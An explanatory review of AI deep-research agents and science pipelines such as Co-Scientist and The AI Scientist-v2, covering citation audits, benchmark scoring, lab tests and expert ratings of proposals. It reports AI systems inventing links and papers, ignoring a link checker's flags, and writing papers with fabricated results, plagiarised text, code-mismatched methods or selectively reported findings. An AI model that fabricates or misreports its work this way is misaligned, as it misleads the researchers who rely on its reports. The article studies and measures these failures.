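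They describe the shares of invented citations as lower bounds, which seems too confident. A real page that the archive never saved and that later went offline would count as invented, which raises the figure. Links also die over time, so an audit done longer after the reports were written will find more dead ones. Neither effect is likely to explain the wide gap between Gemini and OpenAI, since both products' reports went through the same test. Both products have since moved to newer models, however.

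Dead and invented links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let three models with web search call it while answering 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. Between 10 and 20% of links stayed unclassified because of paywalls, blocks or timeouts, and most of the unclassified links in a sample were real.

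A working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. In the finance reports of *Deep FinResearch Bench*, also from April 2026, readers could not verify 10 to 20% of claims from their citations, most often because of wrong details like the Amazon date. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes how a team at the Chinese phone maker Oppo analyzed about 1,000 reports. Nearly 20% of the errors (not of all statements) were plausible inventions, such as an exact 30.2% annual return over 20 years for an investment fund whose returns aren't public.

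### Newer models and the cost of more searching

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 newer models in May 2026. They ran each model inside their own research agent on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, so the results describe the models, not the products. Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have also run in the products.

Their software pairs each sentence with its links and checks whether each link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. A program does the first check, and a model judge does the other two.

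| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models did not always support more of their facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supported 58.7% of its facts, up from 51.8% for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

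Some of the failures probably come from the method. The software assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own, so a link meant only for the last sentence can produce several failures. The judge also scores a claim as unsupported when it is uncertain, and the team checked only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The true rates may well be higher than those in the table, but the order of the three columns should hold, because a page must open to be on topic and must be on topic to support a sentence.

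More worryingly, the cited pages supported a smaller share of claims when agents could search more. Onweller and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at seven limits, from 2 to 150 tool calls. With a limit of 2, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every limit.

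They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model combining more passages confuses which fact came from which page. Possibly, an agent that has read more also writes more specific sentences, each combining several sources, so that no single page supports the whole sentence. Either way, the drop is a reason for caution about the deepest settings. Google's typical developer run makes about 80 searches and Deep Research Max up to 160, well into the range where these two models did worse. Google's agents may handle long runs better than a test agent does, but the company has not published a comparable measurement.

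Systems built for academic writing invent references less often, at least by their makers' count. *BizSage* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for business research and checks every citation in 20 survey articles from each of several systems against Crossref, a registry of published papers. BizSage had no invented entries among 894 citations, while its rivals InternAgent-1.5 and EvoScientist had five and two respectively. However, about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations came from unrelated fields, a problem that link checks and title searches would miss.

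### What the quality scores leave out

Developers mostly compare finished reports with DeepResearch Bench. Its tasks cover 22 fields and come from experts, and its main score rests on a method called RACE. A model judge draws up weighted criteria for each task in four dimensions, which are comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. It then scores the report and a strong reference report on the same criteria. The final score is relative:

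score = report's points ÷ (report's points + reference's points)

A report with 7.0 points against a reference with 7.5 gets 7.0/(7.0 + 7.5), or 48.3 out of 100. A score near 50 therefore means that the judge found the report about as good as the reference, not that half the report is right.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* scores Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research at 48.92 and OpenAI's agent at 46.45. Most of the gap is in insight (48.30 against 43.73), and the two agents tied on following instructions. In the link audit, which used the same benchmark, Gemini's agent invented links almost four times as often as OpenAI's. It could still score higher because none of the four dimensions requires the judge to open a source.

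The benchmark has a separate citation measure, called FACT, which checks whether a cited page supports the statement. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) explains that FACT doesn't assess whether the source is authoritative or the statement true, so a content farm that repeats a false figure would count as good support. The judge has also changed. By September 2026 the benchmark used GPT-5.5, so a score from autumn 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2025.

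*ResearchRubrics* replaces the reference report with more than 2,500 criteria, which experts spent more than 2,800 hours writing. They cover factual grounding, sound reasoning and clarity. Even the leading agents, including those from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed context implied by the question and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved. Such criteria can catch omissions that a citation check can't, like the working parents in the school question. But they catch only the omissions that an expert thought of, and a false statement on a point outside the list doesn't lower the score.

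Published comparisons on this test also need careful reading. The LongCat report averages only completed grades, so a system doesn't lose marks for a missing report. Its overall figure for Claude comes from another source, without grades for individual tasks. *DRACO*, which Perplexity published in February 2026, scores citation quality as a separate category and compares products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, with Perplexity's own product ranked first.

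In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues call the underlying problem the "Mirage of Synthesis". A fluent report whose citations match its sentences can still contain false facts and bad reasoning, and a judge without tools cannot look anything up. Model judges also make simpler mistakes. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), 63.5% of their errors came from judging a report on features unrelated to the rubric, 7.7% from overlooking missing or fictional references, and another 7.7% from mistaking length and tidy formatting for quality.

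Rubrics can detect false facts when two reports are otherwise identical. In June 2026, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) took 750 reports and made a second copy of each with three to five facts changed, such as a name, a date or a "not". Rubrics written from the question alone gave the true copy the higher score in 86.8% of pairs, and rubrics written from specific pieces of evidence did so in 93.9%. This is an easy test, because reports from two different agents also differ in length, structure and choice of topics, and those differences can easily obscure a few wrong dates.

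## How do multi-agent systems built for science differ?

The agents in a scientific pipeline play different parts in making and testing an idea. One proposes a hypothesis, another looks for faults in it, another compares it with rival hypotheses, and in some systems another writes and runs the code that tests it. Claude's Research also uses several agents, but its subagents all do the same work, searching and reading, each on its own part of the question. A deep-research agent reports what other people have found, whereas a scientific pipeline produces a claim that may be new, and existing documents can't settle whether a new claim is true.

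### Two workflows in one framework

In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a deep-research agent and a proposal-writing agent with the same tools, which makes it easy to see how the two differ. AgentSPEX is a language for writing an agent's workflow in a plain text file. Each entry is an instruction to the model, a loop, or a call to another workflow, and software carries out the entries in order.

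The deep-research workflow has two settings. Breadth is the number of queries at each level of the search, and depth is the number of levels. With a breadth of four and a depth of three, the agent would send four queries about school hours, read the results, send four follow-up queries, read those results, and send four more. In the proposal workflow, a stage called Thinker finds an idea and a stage called Writer writes it up.

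| Step | Deep-research workflow | Proposal workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching | Takes the user's question | Checks whether the request is safe |
| Searching | Runs queries in parallel, level by level | Retrieves related papers from OpenAlex, a free index of research |
| Using the results | Extracts findings | Drafts an idea, compares it with the related papers and refines it |
| Stopping | Reaches the set depth | Judges the idea new enough |
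| Writing | Writes one report from the findings | Writes the sections in order while other agents find and insert references |

The two workflows search in much the same way but stop for different reasons. A report on school hours is finished when the search is finished, while a proposal is finished when the model can't find its idea in the papers it retrieved. The agents in the literature tests often missed half or more of the experts' papers, so an idea can pass as new because the search missed the study that already tried it.

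A pipeline's stages are fixed in advance, whereas a deep-research agent mostly chooses its own next step. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that fixing the stages helps. They compared software that took GPT-5 through hand-written stages one at a time with a single instruction that listed the same stages and left GPT-5 to decide how to follow them. The enforced stages scored 83.3% against 77.8% on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, and 43.7% against 33.8% on multiple-choice questions about AI research papers. On a writing benchmark, which they ran with a Claude model, the gap was only 81.0 to 80.3.

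Wang and colleagues presented the deep-research and proposal agents only as demonstrations and ran other workflows on the paper's seven benchmarks, so the benchmark results don't measure the quality of either agent's output. The results do weaken Tobin's objection that hand-designed workflows fail because nobody can anticipate every situation. That objection seems strongest for open-ended requests. Every scientific project includes some of the same steps, such as comparing a new idea with earlier work, and requiring the model to take them does little harm.

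### How Co-Scientist makes and ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist does much more between the search and the write-up. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls it the most ambitious attempt to treat generating ideas as a search through a population of candidates. Google presented Co-Scientist in February 2025, when it ran on Gemini 2.0, and *Nature* published the research on 19 May 2026. The same day, Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

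A run goes through six steps:

1. The scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor agent breaks it into tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which work in parallel. The scientist can add ideas, reviews and comments throughout.
2. A generation agent reads the literature, simulates a debate between scientists, and writes hypotheses.
3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It searches the web for evidence, steps through the proposed mechanism to see where it would break down, and checks the assumptions behind it.
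4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and picks a winner. A proximity agent works out which hypotheses resemble each other.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the strongest hypotheses. The results join the contest as new entries.
6. Another agent summarises what winning and losing hypotheses had in common, and the software passes this on to the other agents for the next round. At the end, it turns the top hypotheses into an overview with proposed experiments.

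Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* describes the system's reflection agent as a "virtual peer reviewer" and its ranking stage as an "idea tournament".

Suppose the goal is to explain why later school hours might raise grades. The generation agent might propose one hypothesis that pupils sleep longer and another that fewer pupils miss the first lesson. The evolution agent could combine these into a sharper hypothesis, that the gain is largest for pupils with the longest journeys, who lose the most sleep and arrive late most often. This is more useful to a researcher because it predicts a difference between groups that a study could look for.

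Google calls the feedback in the last step a self-improving loop. The improvement lasts only for the run. Unlike reinforcement learning, the loop does not change the model's parameters, only the text that the agents receive.

### One contest, with numbers

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses from the results of the pairwise contests using Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each hypothesis starts with a standard rating, 1200 in Google's 2025 version, then gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses. More surprising results change the ratings more.

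Say the hypothesis about longer sleep has already won some contests and stands at 1300, and the hypothesis about missed first lessons is new and stands at 1200. The expected score of the newcomer is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1300 − 1200) ÷ 400)) = 0.36

which means that, going by the ratings, it should win about 36% of the time. The ranking agent then compares the two and picks the newcomer. The update is

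new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the largest possible change. With K at 32, a common value in chess, the newcomer moves to 1200 + 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 1220. The sleep hypothesis drops by the same 20 points, to about 1280. Had the sleep hypothesis won, as the ratings predicted, it would have gained only about 12.

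Ratings let the system rank many hypotheses without comparing every pair. Fifty hypotheses make 1,225 pairs. If the model reads 4,000 tokens per comparison, covering all the pairs takes about 5 million tokens, some 20 times the input of a typical Google Deep Research run. Skipping most pairs leaves more computation for new hypotheses and those near the top of the ranking.

A rating only measures a hypothesis relative to the others in the same run. The best of fifty poor ideas will still rank first, and its rating will keep rising for a while as the contests continue, even if nobody has improved it. A rising top rating is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are getting better.

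The larger problem is that debate scores, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents "all reduce to one model grading another", as *Autonomous Research Agents* points out. If the grading model favours confident, detailed hypotheses, repeated contests will reproduce that bias. Google tested its ratings in 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right about 78% of the time. That is reassuring, but GPQA's questions have settled answers that a well-read model can recognise, and new hypotheses don't yet.

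### What the laboratory tests found

Google's collaborators therefore tested some hypotheses in the laboratory. For the test in the *Nature* paper, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and combinations of drugs that might work better together than separately. Expert scientists guided the work and chose which suggestions to test on leukaemia cells grown in dishes. Some of the drugs suppressed the cells at concentrations that doctors could plausibly reach in a patient.

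The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats these experiments as evidence for the hypotheses that the scientists tested, but not as proof that the drugs help patients or as an example of software doing experiments. I would add that the design can't separate the system's contribution from that of the experts, who picked from its list. Separating the two would require running the same tests on a second list, drawn up by experts or a simpler search.

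Google's 2025 paper reported two more tests. In one, Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring), and drugs aimed at some of them reduced signs of scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. In the other, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. Its top hypothesis matched theirs. This shows that the system can reach a correct explanation, but it is a single case, and the researchers chose the question knowing the answer.

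Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the *Nature* paper presents only biological data, although Google says the system will also work for physics. The hypotheses are also mostly simple, of the form "this drug will work for that disease". Such hypotheses suit a system that produces long lists because a laboratory can put many drugs through one standard test, whereas a proposal to change the hours of 40 schools can be tried only once.

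### How The AI Scientist-v2 gets from an idea to a paper

Machine-learning experiments are computer programs, so an AI system can run them itself. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, that runs experiments and then writes the paper. It starts by forming an idea in the style of an abstract or grant proposal, and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, as it does so to see whether the idea is new. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same project, adds that the system can discard ideas too close to existing work.

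An agent that manages the experiments then takes the idea through four stages:

| Stage | Purpose | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a minimal version working | A basic prototype runs |
| Tuning | Find good settings, such as how fast the model learns | Training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
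| Ablation | Remove parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out |

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of programs. Suppose it runs three draft programs and one crashes. The system marks that one as "buggy" and stores the error message. A model that can read images checks the charts from the other two for missing labels or misleading displays. If it finds a problem, that program is also marked as buggy. The system then picks several programs to build on in parallel. It adds a branch to each, which tries to repair the error if the program is buggy or improve the result if it works. A language model decides which working programs look most promising, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next stage.

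The first version of The AI Scientist started from a template that a person had written for each topic, then revised a single program step by step. The later version uses a tree search, which lets it abandon a bad start, and it no longer needs the template.

Picking the best of many branches can make a result look better than it is, and the paper's design only partly prevents this. The system reruns the chosen experiments with different random starting points and reports the average and the spread, which guards against a lucky run. But even if every number is accurate, the result can still be inflated if the system chose among dozens of variants by their scores on the same data used for the reported results.

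The writing model drafts the whole paper in one pass, a reasoning model revises it, and another language model reviews the result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes a similar write-up, based on plots and on notes that the model makes after each experiment in the style of a laboratory journal. An error in the notes can pass into the text, as can an error in a subagent's summary in a deep-research system.

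Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions, and would have been accepted if people had written it. It tested a way of helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, but the method brought no significant gain and sometimes did harm. The reviewers liked the honest negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked. Yamada's team also found inaccurate captions, a vague description of the method and possible overlap between datasets.

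The result was a first, but a modest one, because workshops have a lower bar than the main conference, the other two papers fell short, and the team chose which papers to submit. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports a main-conference acceptance at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, for a paper that researchers produced with a similar system. They checked the paper thoroughly and edited it before submission, and they take responsibility for its claims. The acceptance is therefore better evidence of what researchers can do with such a tool than of the quality of the tool's unedited output.

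### Co-Scientist in the laboratory and at the keyboard

In August 2026, Google extended Co-Scientist from hypotheses to experiments and papers. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it in three fields with different amounts of human help.

People led the work in materials science. Co-Scientist, connected to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin films from gases, designed a safer way to make MXenes, very thin layered materials that usually require a toxic etching step. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the reactor produced a layered material that resembles the target, but the team hasn't yet confirmed its atomic structure. In a separate test, the system wrote recipes for three semiconductor films one molecule thick, and each grew on the first attempt. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's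 report, this cut recipe development time from days to minutes. Staff still loaded the samples by hand, and the crystals from the fast method were smaller and less even than those from an optimised recipe. Schmidgall doesn't know whether the recipes would work in another laboratory.

In the biology test, which was a collaboration, Co-Scientist built software to analyse images of engineered *E. coli* bacteria, then predicted the patterns that colonies would form at different concentrations of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements on three of four shape features. The tested conditions fell between ones the system had already seen, so the result doesn't show that it could predict the behaviour of a different organism.

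In computer science, the system worked alone after people had set it up, and designed a medical question-answering program that writes many candidate answers in parallel and refines them. The program outscored six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, on two difficult versions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three doctors then compared its answers blind with those of plain Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program did significantly better in one of nine categories, with a lower risk of harmful answers. The automatic grader's scores also agreed poorly with the doctors'. When a system improves its work by raising a benchmark score, any gap between the benchmark and what people care about carries over into the work.

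### Checking a manuscript against the experiment log

A pipeline that writes its own papers can also make up their results. In *FabScore*, Zhao, Ng and colleagues (2026) count it as fabrication when a paper's method differs from the code or a reported result differs from what the code produces when run.

In the extended Co-Scientist, a paper earns a lower reward if it contains fabrication or plagiarism, and a verification module compares the numbers in the manuscript with the code's run log. If the draft gives a gain of 0.21 and the log shows 0.12, the module removes the claim.

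Thirty experts reviewed 150 machine-written papers without knowing which system had produced them, for a total of 450 reviews:

| Share of papers with | Co-Scientist with the reliability modules | Co-Scientist without them | A comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely fabricated data | 0% | – | 44% |
| Near-plagiarised content | 16% | – | 60% |

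The drop from 46% to 4% is the most useful figure because it compares the same system with and without the modules. The 4% itself is less certain. If the papers were split evenly, it represents two papers out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. One paper in six still contained near-plagiarised content.

Schmidgall names two remaining problems. Some papers describe a method that doesn't match the code, which comparing numbers won't reveal. Others report only the favourable results. Suppose a pipeline tests whether later school hours affect eight separate outcomes, from mathematics to attendance, and they affect none of them. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 34% chance that at least one outcome will look significant, and a paper that reports only that outcome will still match the log.

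*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a pipeline with a check for this problem. Before any writing starts, the software compares the results with the execution record. It confirms that the agent opened the requested dataset, accounts for every test the agent ran, and looks for circular predictions. It also requires the headline finding to come from a primary test, so that a lucky secondary result can't be promoted afterward. A second check compares the manuscript's claims with the same record. An audit from Google Research's *Science One Framework* instead reruns the code independently and compares the resulting score with the one in the paper. Google Research has applied it to several systems, including The AI Scientist-v2. None of these checks assesses whether the experiment was worth doing.

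### A report, a list of hypotheses and a paper

| Output | What to check it against | Cost | Where a person steps in | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited report, from a deep-research agent | The pages it cites | $1–7 a run, by Google's estimates for its developer agents | Edits the search plan and opens the sources | Misses papers, or cites a page that doesn't support the sentence |
| Ranked hypotheses with test protocols, from Co-Scientist | Rival hypotheses, then laboratory results for the few that scientists test | Possibly millions of tokens for the tournament, and far more for the laboratory work | Sets the goal, comments during the run, and chooses and runs the tests | An idea that persuades the judge but is false, impractical or already known |
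| Full paper with code, from The AI Scientist-v2 or the extended Co-Scientist | The code, its log and a rerun | For The AI Scientist-v2, roughly $20–25 in model fees in 2025, plus processors | Chooses which papers to submit and answers for their claims | Invented or selectively reported results, or a method that doesn't match the code |

Checking the results is a much bigger burden than paying the model fees. A reader can open a cited page in a minute, and a computer can rerun a small machine-learning experiment overnight, but a laboratory needs weeks to run a test on leukaemia cells. This helps explain why the most complete automation so far is in machine learning, and why elsewhere people still chose the drugs, loaded the samples and gave 25 rounds of feedback.

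A list of hypotheses is the hardest of these outputs to check quickly. Its citations support the background but not the new claims, and there is no code to rerun. The same is true of a research proposal, whichever kind of system wrote it, so most teams that want an assessment without running the study ask experts to rate the text.

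## How good are the research proposals that these agents draft?

Since late 2025, several teams have tested research proposals written by AI systems. Experts mostly find the proposals clear and fairly original, but are less convinced that they are feasible. Almost none of these tests used a commercial deep-research agent, and the one study that lists "Deep Research" in its results table probably tested an imitation of one.

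### What a usable proposal contains

*AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for machine-written proposals, requires a title, question, hypothesis, method, experiments, baselines (existing methods to compare against), success criteria, related work, limitations and a resource plan. Medical proposals need more. The prompt in *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* also included preliminary data, rules on which patients to admit, a visit schedule, a calculation of how many patients the study needs, and alternative strategies if something goes wrong. According to *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), grant applications run to 20–40 pages, in a format that differs between funders, and reviewers also look for milestones over several years and evidence of the applicant's earlier work.

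A search for existing work can supply only some of these parts. The example in the table is the earlier proposal to test later school hours.

| Part | In the school proposal | What a search can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Question and hypothesis | Whether a later first bell raises mathematics scores through longer sleep | Questions that others have left open, but not which one is worth a year's work |
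| Earlier work | Districts that changed their hours, and what they measured | Most of it, apart from the papers the search misses |
| Claim to be new | Nobody has run this trial before | A study that disproves the claim, but never proof that none exists |
| Method and success criteria | Random choice of schools, one common test, a result that would count against the hypothesis | Designs and tests that others have used |
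| Number of schools | 40 | The figures needed for the calculation |
| Resources and time | Bus contracts, 400 sleep trackers, a statistician, one school year | Prices and typical durations, but not what this team has |
| Risks | Some districts may also shorten the school day | Problems that earlier studies reported |
| Preliminary data and record | A pilot by the same team, agreements with districts | Only what the team has published |

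The number of schools shows how a search result becomes part of a design. When a trial assigns whole schools, the standard formula is

schools per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m] ÷ d²

Here *m* is the number of pupils tested in each school, and *d* is the smallest gain the study should detect, in standard deviations of the test score. ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

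Suppose a search finds that ρ is about 0.14 and that earlier studies saw gains of about 0.2. With 100 pupils per school, the trial needs 59 schools per group, or 118 in all. The 40 schools in the proposal could reliably detect only gains of about 0.34 or more, although the gain predicted in the proposal is small. An agent would improve the proposal by finding those two figures and calculating the number of schools needed, rather than copying "40 schools" from a similar paper.

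Searching the literature is also the obvious way to check whether a study is new. Bencze and colleagues, who ran the dental-implant test, recommend ChatGPT deep research for a first assessment of a question's novelty and feasibility. But they tested only its literature search, which missed about half of the eligible papers. It also made up papers and gave reasons for excluding them.

### How much searching adds to a plan

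In Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), *Idea2Plan*, a team at Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan measured what a search tool adds. They took 200 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, extracted the idea from each abstract, and asked models to turn the idea into a plan. A model judge then answered yes-or-no questions drawn from the full paper, such as whether the plan defined a suitable measure of success. GPT-5 scored the same with and without search:

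| Section of the plan | GPT-5 without search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| Key literature | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| Methods | 70.9% | 68.4% |
| Experiments | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Resources, compliance and ethics | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Average | 62.0% | 61.9% |

The literature section was the weakest, and searching barely improved it. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes filled their plans with irrelevant details from the search results. When the researchers instead supplied up to three well-chosen papers, every model improved, by 0.3 to 9.9 points.

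The test is only a rough guide to commercial products. The agent tested could run at most five searches and read summaries of at most five papers, while a typical run of Google's agent makes about 80 searches. The researchers also left timelines, logistics and staff expertise out of the plans, because a model can't easily determine them. A good score for "resources" therefore doesn't mean a particular team could do the work.

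In small trials, search engines given an idea could return the paper it came from, so in the experiment the researchers blocked that paper and everything that cited it. The trials suggest that a search can show that a proposed study has already been done, at least when the idea and the paper use similar words.

### The study with a "Deep Research" entry

In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) compared five ways of generating a proposal. The "GPT Deep Research" workflow breaks a problem into a tree of smaller questions, explores them in parallel and combines the findings. The "Gemini 3 Pro" workflow loads many abstracts into a long context window and looks for gaps. The baseline, called reflection, drafts a proposal and then criticises it. The other two workflows are named after Google's Co-Scientist and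 Sakana AI's second AI Scientist.

Six experts, from doctoral students to early-career faculty, rated the proposals from 0 to 5 without knowing which workflow had produced them. Feasibility meant that a doctoral-level researcher could realistically do the work in one to two months.

| Workflow | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Co-Scientist | 4.17 | 3.00 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.17 | 2.83 | 3.33 |
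| GPT Deep Research | 3.83 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Sakana AI v2 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Reflection | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.33 |

The novelty gap among the top three is too small to mean much. Each average comes from six ratings, so 4.17 is 25 points out of 30 and 3.83 is 23. A single expert could have closed the gap by giving GPT Deep Research two more points. The reflection baseline scored 13 points, which is a more convincing difference.

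The paper also lists novelty by field. Its caption gives six ratings for each entry, but the scores fit only one or two. GPT Deep Research scores 3 for AI, 4 for multi-agent systems, 4 for biotechnology, 5 for climate and 3.5 for industry. If each field had six ratings, the overall mean would be 3.90. The published mean is 3.83, which matches one rating for each of the first four fields and two for industry, because (3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 3.5 + 3.5) ÷ 6 = 3.83. The same weighting reproduces the novelty scores of the other four workflows.

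Each field except industry apparently had only one rater. Saraogi and colleagues emphasize that novelty averaged 4.00 for climate and 3.20 for chemistry and biotechnology, but this compares one expert's scores with another's. In AI, the expert gave the reflection baseline a 4 and GPT Deep Research a 3.

The abstract also gives an average novelty of 4.17 for workflows that break a problem into parts and those that use a long context. GPT Deep Research, the study's main example of breaking a problem into parts, scored 3.83, but a reader who saw only the abstract would think it had tied for first place.

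It probably wasn't OpenAI's product anyway. Saraogi and colleagues describe their workflows as "adapted from" existing research agents, and the details differ from the originals:

- Their GPT Deep Research ran on GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI's product skipped when it moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2.
- Their Sakana workflow mutates a population of ideas, while the published AI Scientist-v2 searches a tree of programs.
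- Their Co-Scientist workflow simulates a laboratory meeting, while Google's system ranks hypotheses in a tournament.

The study compares five prompting designs, so its scores shouldn't guide a choice between products. The researchers didn't check the proposals for similarity to published work and report no check of the proposals' citations, so the novelty scores reflect how original a proposal seemed to a reader.

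All five workflows scored 3.00 or less on feasibility, which was also the weak point of Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained model. Saraogi and colleagues found a weak positive correlation of 0.23 between novelty and feasibility, which they take as support for the view that creativity need not reduce feasibility. But with 30 ratings, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.14 and 0.54, so the data can't rule out a modest trade-off.

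### Whether more steps make better proposals

The five workflows above all have several steps, and the paper credits that structure for the originality of the best ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Ideation Arena*, collecting over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists, who compared anonymous proposals in pairs and chose the better one. Each system had to propose a new method from the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references.

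The researchers turned the votes into ratings like those in Co-Scientist's tournament. They ran five research agents on two models, and had each model write proposals by itself.

| System | Rating on DeepSeek V3.2 | Rating on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model by itself | 1,100 | 830 |
| AI-Researcher | 1,277 | 972 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930 | 843 |
| ResearchAgent | 911 | 839 |
| SciMON | 872 | 728 |
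| MOOSE-Chem | 821 | 675 |

AI-Researcher improved on both models it was built on. On DeepSeek V3.2, its lead of 177 points means that experts should prefer its proposal about 73% of the time. But in six of the ten pairings of agent and model, the agent did worse than the model alone. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. ResearchAgent on DeepSeek used about 119,000 tokens per proposal, the most of any system, and scored 189 points below the plain model, which used about 15,000. GPT-5.1 without an agent had the highest rating of all, 1,294.

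The ratings partly reflect how thorough a proposal looks. The highest-rated systems wrote out formulas, algorithms and experimental plans, while the lowest-rated often produced something closer to an abstract. Experts also preferred the longer of two proposals slightly more often than not. They judged novelty from the supplied papers and their own knowledge, without looking anything up. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time.

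No deep-research product took part, and none could have done so properly, because Chen and colleagues switched off all searching to give every system the same information. That puts some agents at a greater disadvantage than others. SciMON, for example, normally retrieves earlier work and rewrites its idea until the idea differs enough from that work.

### Proposals under a fixed budget

AlphaIdeaBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, has 100 tasks, half from calls for papers at machine-learning workshops and half from open problems listed in survey articles. Every proposal must stay within the resources of a small academic laboratory: four A100 graphics processors, 200 hours of processor time, $200 for using commercial models, eight weeks, and 40 hours of human labelling.

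A model judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria in three groups:

- Validity covers grounding in earlier work, a clear problem, a method that addresses it, and a test that the idea could fail.
- Novelty covers the problem, the method, the scenario (a new setting that forces a redesign) and the insight into why something happens.
- Feasibility covers the technique, the data, the budget and whether the measurements could confirm the claim.

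Zhou and colleagues ran eight published research agents on the same model, again Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these agents normally go on to run experiments, but here they stopped at the proposal.

| Agent | Overall | Method novelty | Scenario novelty | Technical feasibility | Budget feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoI-Agent | 4.31 | 3.38 | 1.87 | 4.98 | 4.86 |
| SciMON | 4.29 | 3.95 | 1.47 | 4.69 | 4.27 |
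| AI-Researcher | 4.18 | 3.35 | 1.25 | 4.94 | 4.35 |
| Virtual Scientists | 4.17 | 3.05 | 1.80 | 4.77 | 4.79 |
| ResearchAgent | 4.12 | 3.14 | 1.38 | 4.91 | 4.88 |
| AI Scientist (first version) | 4.05 | 3.45 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 4.51 |
| Agent Laboratory | 4.04 | 2.87 | 1.25 | 4.65 | 4.55 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 4.02 | 3.17 | 1.42 | 3.83 | 4.73 |

The agents' overall scores are similar because nearly all of them scored close to 5 on validity and feasibility. They differ mainly in novelty, and all did badly at moving a problem to a new setting.

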